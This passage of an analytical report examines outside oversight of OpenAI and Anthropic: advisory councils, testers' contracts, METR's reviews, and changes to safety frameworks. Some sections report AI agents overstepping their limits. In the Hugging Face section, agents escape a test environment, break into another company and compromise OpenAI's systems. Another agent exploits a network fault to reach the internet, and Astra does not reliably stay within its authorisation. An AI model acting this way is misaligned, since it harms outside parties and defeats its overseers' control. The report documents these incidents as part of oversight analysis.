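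Whatever the reason for Beiermeister's departure, the company lost a senior person who shared the council's doubts. The council's members met with OpenAI only occasionally and depended on people inside to press their case between meetings. In July 2026 OpenAI hired John Buckley, an experienced specialist formerly of Lego and Google, to lead child safety policy on the product policy team, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*. His arrival strengthened the team but does not explain why Beiermeister left.

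### The council and the feature since March

OpenAI has continued to cite the council in public. On 27 February 2026, about a month after the reported confrontation, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the company was "working closely" with the council's experts on a new feature, Trusted Contact. It did not mention adult mode, and the public learned of the council's disagreement only later, through a leak.

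In May, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. OpenAI may alert that person if its software and then a human reviewer find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The alert contains no transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the council informed the work and quotes one member, the computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury, in support. This may well be a good feature that the council improved, but companies also like to advertise this sort of cooperation. Bietti's worry about boards lending legitimacy applies when the public hears only the endorsements.

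The council has apparently shrunk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* confirms that it began with eight experts, but by mid-June 2026 the announcement on OpenAI's website named only six. Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski were missing, and the page, which still carried its October 2025 date, did not explain why. They may have resigned, finished an agreed term or left for another reason. There is no public sign that any member has resigned over adult mode. As late as October 2026, one member, Mathilde Cerioli, who studies how AI affects children's development, spoke on a panel at an OpenAI forum on teenagers, according to Langreo (2026), in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*.

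The council has not published any advice, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would keep "sharing what comes out of this work", but it has done so through product posts it writes itself. DeepMind's health reviewers had to publish a report every year. If the well-being council had followed the same rule, people could read its objections to adult mode in its own words.

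In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections for users who say they are under 18 or whom its age-detection system identifies as minors. The launch made that system's accuracy more important. *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by a researcher at the think tank RAND, pointed out that the company had not published what share of actual teenagers the system identifies. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* also said that nobody outside the company knew how well it detects teens who give a false age. Until OpenAI publishes that share, outsiders can't tell whether it has dealt with the council's concern about minors.

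Adult mode still had no launch date in early September, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The legal risk has grown since then. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. This risk gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep the feature on hold even if it never consults the council about it again.

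### Whether the council constrained OpenAI

OpenAI consulted the council before launching adult mode, but after Altman had announced it publicly. If the unnamed sources are right, the company had also decided what to do before the January meeting, where it told the members its plans. Giving them months to object was better than the days Axon gave its board over the school drones, but not as good as asking for their advice before deciding.

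The hold may have reduced OpenAI's revenue and growth, since Altman expected explicit content to increase both. But investors doubted that it would earn much, and OpenAI had no existing sales of such content to lose. The council's advice may be partly responsible for any loss, but nobody can say how much, and OpenAI has never publicly credited the council with the decision.

The hold had lasted more than five months by early September 2026, and there is no public sign of a launch since. OpenAI has not promised to make the hold permanent, to publish the research before lifting it, or to consult the council again.

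## OpenAI's outside testers and its safety committee

The well-being council advises OpenAI on how ChatGPT affects the people who use it. For larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI asks outside organizations to test its models or to check the company's own tests. These testers may learn a good deal about a model, but they can't stop OpenAI from releasing it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors, can delay or stop a release, though there is no clear public record that it has ever done so.

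### Outside evaluation in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest published. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

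OpenAI's commitments on outside testing leave most of the decisions to the company. If it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outsiders to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders attack its safeguards if it thinks that is warranted and "if high quality third-party testing is available". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it reviews. OpenAI could therefore release a model it rates as High capability without any outside evaluation and still keep all of these commitments.

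The wording is firmer on security. For High models, OpenAI requires "third-party auditors" to regularly check the controls that protect its systems from intruders. So the only outside check that the company can't waive covers a model's security, not its capabilities. In the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI had told its Preparedness team to help coordinate "third-party auditing" more generally.

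A decent argument for flexible wording is that a new danger may have no competent outside tester, and a strict rule could delay a release until one small nonprofit has time to test it. But OpenAI could address this by promising to explain each exception. It does promise to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, so readers may be able to tell when outside testers weren't involved, though not necessarily why.

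Outside opinions also affect a release only indirectly. They form part of the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk. The group cannot "filibuster", because the company's leadership can decide without it.

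The 2025 revision also gave OpenAI more discretion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The revision's text is a little stricter than that summary. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

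In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Its section on outside experts begins, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so OpenAI still treated outside review as optional a year after the 2025 revision.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Unlike members of the advisory boards described so far, the safety committee's members help govern OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, they can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board of directors "may reverse a decision". None of the outside boards in these cases could reverse a product launch.

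State governments became involved in the committee's position in 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and set conditions for not opposing it. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the nonprofit kept the exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

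The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI one year to have at least two directors on the nonprofit's board, including the safety committee's chair, who do not also sit on the company's board. That deadline fell in late October 2026. Most of the nonprofit's other directors may sit on both boards. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

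In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) required the company's charter to make its directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", and the rule also covers decisions by members of the safety committee. It would be hard to prove that a director had privately thought about money, but a director who wants to delay a profitable model no longer has to worry that shareholders will call the delay a breach of duty.

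Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions to the two states in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. In 2018, DeepMind's health reviewers had asked for a separation from Alphabet that would be hard to undo, but they didn't get it. The attorneys general got firmer terms from OpenAI largely because they could oppose the deal.

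As far as the public record shows, the committee has never used its power to delay or stop a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about risk and that the committee oversees them, but it gave no example of either happening. The committee may well have won changes in private, since executives who expect a refusal will often fix the problem first. Or it may have approved everything put in front of it. Directors have some reason to be cautious about blocking a release, because several of their predecessors lost their seats after dismissing Sam Altman in 2023.

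### The review of the 2025 open-weight models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download and retrain these models, and OpenAI can't recall them or add safeguards later. Before the release, the company therefore tried to retrain the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and asked outsiders to check its method. OpenAI later explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organizations outside the big AI companies could have repeated the experiment.

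The reviewers were the researcher Daniel Kang, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, details of the training data, results from a trial run on an older model, and an hour to question the paper's authors.

OpenAI kept the review narrow. According to METR (2025), recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, address how to elicit or measure dangerous capabilities, and be achievable within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the danger. METR made one anyway, and OpenAI did not adopt it. Releasing the models was irreversible, but METR did not assess whether OpenAI should do it.

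Both sides published a count of what happened to the advice. The first row below comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Count | Recommendations | Adopted | High urgency | High urgency adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for all three reviewers | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR, for its own advice | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and 1 in part |

The figures are slightly inconsistent. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which would mean the other two reviewers made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI and METR presumably grouped or labeled some items differently. METR also reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17, and the extra one may be the recommendation that METR counted as only partly addressed.

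Much of the advice improved the experiment. OpenAI retrained the model on more material about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill that matters for making a weapon. It also wrote a new test of that skill using procedures not available online, and replaced an outdated virology test. These changes took some work and gave OpenAI a better chance of finding a danger that would have complicated its launch. Most advisers in the earlier cases achieved less. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High, and the company went ahead with the release.

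OpenAI gave reasons for declining three urgent recommendations, and at least one refusal looks sensible. A reviewer wanted to drop a test of laboratory troubleshooting from the criteria for High because it didn't fully reflect real work. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured quite the same thing.

SecureBio also tested the retrained model directly. It found that the model generally beat DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open rival, on tasks relevant to biological weapons, though it was less reliable than OpenAI's own o3. This slightly weakened OpenAI's argument that releasing its model would add little to the danger. OpenAI responded that two newer open models had roughly caught up with the retrained one. That may be right, but OpenAI made the comparison itself.

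The most important disagreement was over the thresholds. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented, saying it had "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR disagreed, because OpenAI had published no such criteria and had described its judgment as "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them.

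This recommendation would have constrained OpenAI more than the others, because a published threshold would let outsiders point out that a later model had crossed it, while better data would improve only one study. Similarly, Meta marks some of its Oversight Board's recommendations "complete" before the board thinks they are.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions but made one material edit. It removed a description of how OpenAI's paper changed between the early draft and the final version in response to the advice on thresholds. OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, had asked for the cut. METR disclosed the cut, but readers still can't see how OpenAI's text changed on the main point in dispute.

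### The terms testers accept

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. It offers to compensate all of them with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says compensation never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers who want to be invited back still have a reason to soften their criticism.

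OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recalls that testers once examined a model much as they would a chatbot, by typing in questions. This method tells them less about a system that can act on its own for hours. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are ready for public release. Where it thinks the work requires more access, it has provided early versions, versions without the usual safeguards and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning, which can show whether the model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

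In its July 2025 answers to a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and final launch candidates. The testers included METR and government institutes in the United States and Britain. This helps address a common complaint that outsiders test a different model from the one the public gets.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum testing period. OpenAI argued in it that more frequent releases require automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional deeper studies. Automated tests are quicker, but they check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and outside testers are most useful for finding dangers that nobody has anticipated.

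METR's work that year shows how much outside testing depends on the company's cooperation. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its training. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. Its November assessment of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, didn't cover the general danger that an AI might sabotage its developer's work. METR wrote that a convincing answer might need "much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer".

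The strictest terms concern publication. Testers sign nondisclosure agreements and must submit their work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the tester's own findings and the terms of the contract. One published contract excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts research on publicly available models. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published excerpts don't restrict it to those grounds when it refuses approval. A tester who found something alarming in an unreleased model would generally need OpenAI's permission to warn anyone outside the company.

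There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used these terms to suppress a finding. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what his organization removed from its GPT-5 report: details of the checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the company's review was reasonable for a publication "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That description fits most outside testing at OpenAI in 2025. The testing gave the public better evidence than the company's word alone, but its terms were more restrictive than those for DeepMind's health reviewers, who signed no secrecy agreement.

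### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI wrote that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

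Hugging Face, the victim, was the first outsider to reveal the problem when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August, as did METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, which outsiders could hardly have studied without OpenAI's internal records. The investigation gave the public a second account of a serious failure that the company might otherwise have described alone.

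It is harder to credit the reports with OpenAI's changes, because the company made most of them before the reports were published. By 18 August it had paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. The investigators may have shared their findings with OpenAI before publishing them. But OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, so it already had a clear reason to act.

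Other outsiders did give some warning. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Their reports were useful evidence that the July failure was not a one-off, although the test arrangements were partly to blame.

OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. Another reason was Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, the company had said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before developing one. It paused work on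 Astra in August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards required. OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the framework by then, so it was setting the standard and judging its own compliance at about the same time.

On 20 September, another agent exploited a network fault during training to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company also replayed the July incident through its new monitoring, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents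 had broken into Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and it is easier to catch an attack after studying it.

Two OpenAI plans from September could give outsiders more to do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training runs. Its aspirational standard for this documentation is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI also said it would let outsiders assess its safety cases and safeguards and investigate serious incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. If OpenAI does this, inquiries like METR's would become a normal part of its work. But the company would still have to agree to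 the scope of each assessment, and could limit access to protect its security and intellectual property.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Seven weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back.

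OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its newest model while competitors were releasing theirs, which looks more like a sacrifice for safety than any of its other decisions described here. But no public account credits an outside tester with finding the problem, or the Safety and Security Committee with stopping the release. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff found the fault and its executives acted on it.

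Outsiders may still have made the decision more likely. After the summer, people across the industry knew what could happen when a model ignored its limits, partly because METR and Redwood had written about it. A second incident involving a model with a known fault would have been very hard to defend. A simpler explanation is commercial, since customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorized. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any record of what the committee asked would help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has not promised to publish either.

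### Closer access from November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two months earlier, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators working inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish what it finds.

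Apollo says six of its people will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Under the terms it describes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its two reports, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than the 2025 contract excerpts, which put no such limit on OpenAI's reasons for withholding approval. They are weaker on what Apollo learns from talking to employees, which it can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

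The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't have the same access as employees. OpenAI called the arrangement a first phase and said it supports the company's commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. Four months is long enough to study a training run in depth, but OpenAI will keep training models after Apollo leaves.

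OpenAI agreed to all this under heavy pressure. California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal records that no tester could publish without OpenAI's approval. Apollo's reports should come sooner, and if they contain bad news, readers will be able to see how much of the evidence OpenAI asked Apollo to remove.

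## Anthropic's scaling policy, its outside reviewers and its trust

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, weakened an earlier promise to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Later that year, in September, it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Outsiders can now see more of what Anthropic does, but the safety promise they can hold it to is weaker.

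### The promise to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own safety frameworks. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model reached a set threshold, the company had to put in place a matching group of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further.

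The scaling policy did some good. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the policy's ASL-3 protections, which include filters against dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Anthropic counts the pressure to have safeguards ready among the policy's successes. That is believable, because releasing the model before the safeguards were ready would have broken the company's promise.

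But Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It then released Opus 4 without the detailed warning signs it had promised for ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". In the same month, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It had arguments for both changes. Capabilities don't advance in distinct levels, and the few employees able to steal a model add little to a danger that comes mainly from large numbers of users.

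Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described its central promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise applied whatever competitors did, and it lasted until February 2026.

Anthropic completely rewrote its scaling policy in Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that can automate AI research.

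In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain the risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed to be at least as safe as those competitors.

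People worry most about a third situation, in which several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause anyway, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. But it always had that freedom, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something.

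### The arguments over the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

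This argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably think so. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a second reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Yet people thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and he accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. He also thought some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

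Critics reply that people had acted on that impression. In a comment on the same LessWrong post, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the policy, for example, can't easily get those years back. Anthropic can cite the warning in the old text to answer the charge that it broke its own rules, but the warning doesn't answer the charge that it let people believe the commitment was firmer.

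The timing also looks awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the consequences of reaching its thresholds just as it was becoming less sure that it hadn't reached one. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. But Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so this model can't have been the original reason for it.

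The research organization GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. They liked the new reports, which still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

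### When Anthropic must let outsiders review its reports

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and some internal ones, and explains why Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular outside review of the risk reports.

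Review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

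Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81. The doubling is relative to both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI and the speed it would expect without that help.

Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. The second is met if any one of the chief executive, the board of directors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) thinks the redactions are extensive enough. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, even if neither condition applies. This is a better safeguard because management doesn't control it, although a review requested by the Trust may be private.

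Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the Trust's approval. The reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and some incentive to be candid. An organization that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income should not qualify, and no one with a close relative or partner at Anthropic should work on the review.

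The reviewers see far more than the public does. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, but it can also redact the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. It must disclose each public redaction and aims to give a brief reason. The reviewers comment on how strong Anthropic's argument is, where they disagree, and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

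A bad review doesn't block the release or development of a model, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about both. They normally approve the risk report before the board and the Trust receive it, and the reviewers can get it up to a week after that. The review may appear weeks after the decision, when many of the models in the report will already be on sale. Anthropic doesn't promise to wait for the review or to answer its criticism.

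The one real check on the chief executive applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report. An outside review could influence that vote if it arrived in time. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

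About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This audit doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were safe.

### METR's reviews

METR, which also tests OpenAI's models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. These reviews seem to have been voluntary, because Anthropic had not publicly concluded that any of its models was highly capable. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report.

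Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it, perhaps in response to the review. METR examined the version of 11 February 2026, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March with a list of the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. In May, METR did much the same for the part of the February risk report on automated research.

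These revisions gave the public a better account of the risk, but Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. Neither review is publicly known to have made Anthropic change the model or restrict its use.

METR did its most important work at Anthropic later that year, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR also received a private version of the August risk report. It published its conclusions on 5 November.

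In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an "early warning threshold" for automated research.

The wider investigation gave more reason to worry. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of test results showed improvement 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

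In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its main estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check.

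### A threshold that Anthropic judges for itself

METR's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for a "highly capable" model. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic could reasonably disagree, because the central estimate on its own index was slightly under two. METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison, while the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress.

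Anthropic has also redefined the line twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it decided that AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the line if other factors slowed progress by as much. The company wanted to identify the start of runaway acceleration, but outsiders have to judge it by a standard that it can revise between reports.

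Before the rewrite, a finding like METR's could have forced Anthropic to stop training a model or hold it back. From March 2025, its policy required one or the other if a model crossed the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research before the required safeguards were in place.

Under the current policy, crossing the threshold would make outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted report. Anthropic also plans to take extra precautions then, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. But it would have to delay a model only if it was clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its close competitors had made a strong case for safety. Neither condition seems likely to be met, because OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength and struggling to control some of them.

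Readers can't settle the matter themselves because they can't see enough of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust METR for much of the remaining case.

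Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but either could justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. He said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

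Anthropic let METR publish all this while preparing to go public, though it could have refused METR access. The finding that the company is accelerating while its chief executive calls for a slowdown is mildly embarrassing, but there is no public sign that it made Anthropic slow down.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it special shares so that trustees with no financial stake in the company could elect part of its board. Under the original design, the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board and would choose their own successors. These powers make the Trust potentially much stronger than an advisory board.

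The Trust's power has limits. Trustees elect directors but don't give them orders, and a director they chose may well agree with management. The original terms also let a large enough majority of the other shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That provision could matter more after a stock market listing, which would bring in investors who never agreed to an experiment in corporate governance.

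The Trust has a smaller role in the scaling policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The trustees can therefore object to a new version but can't veto it. Anthropic's history of the policy lists what changed in each version, but not what the trustees advised about dropping the unconditional promise.

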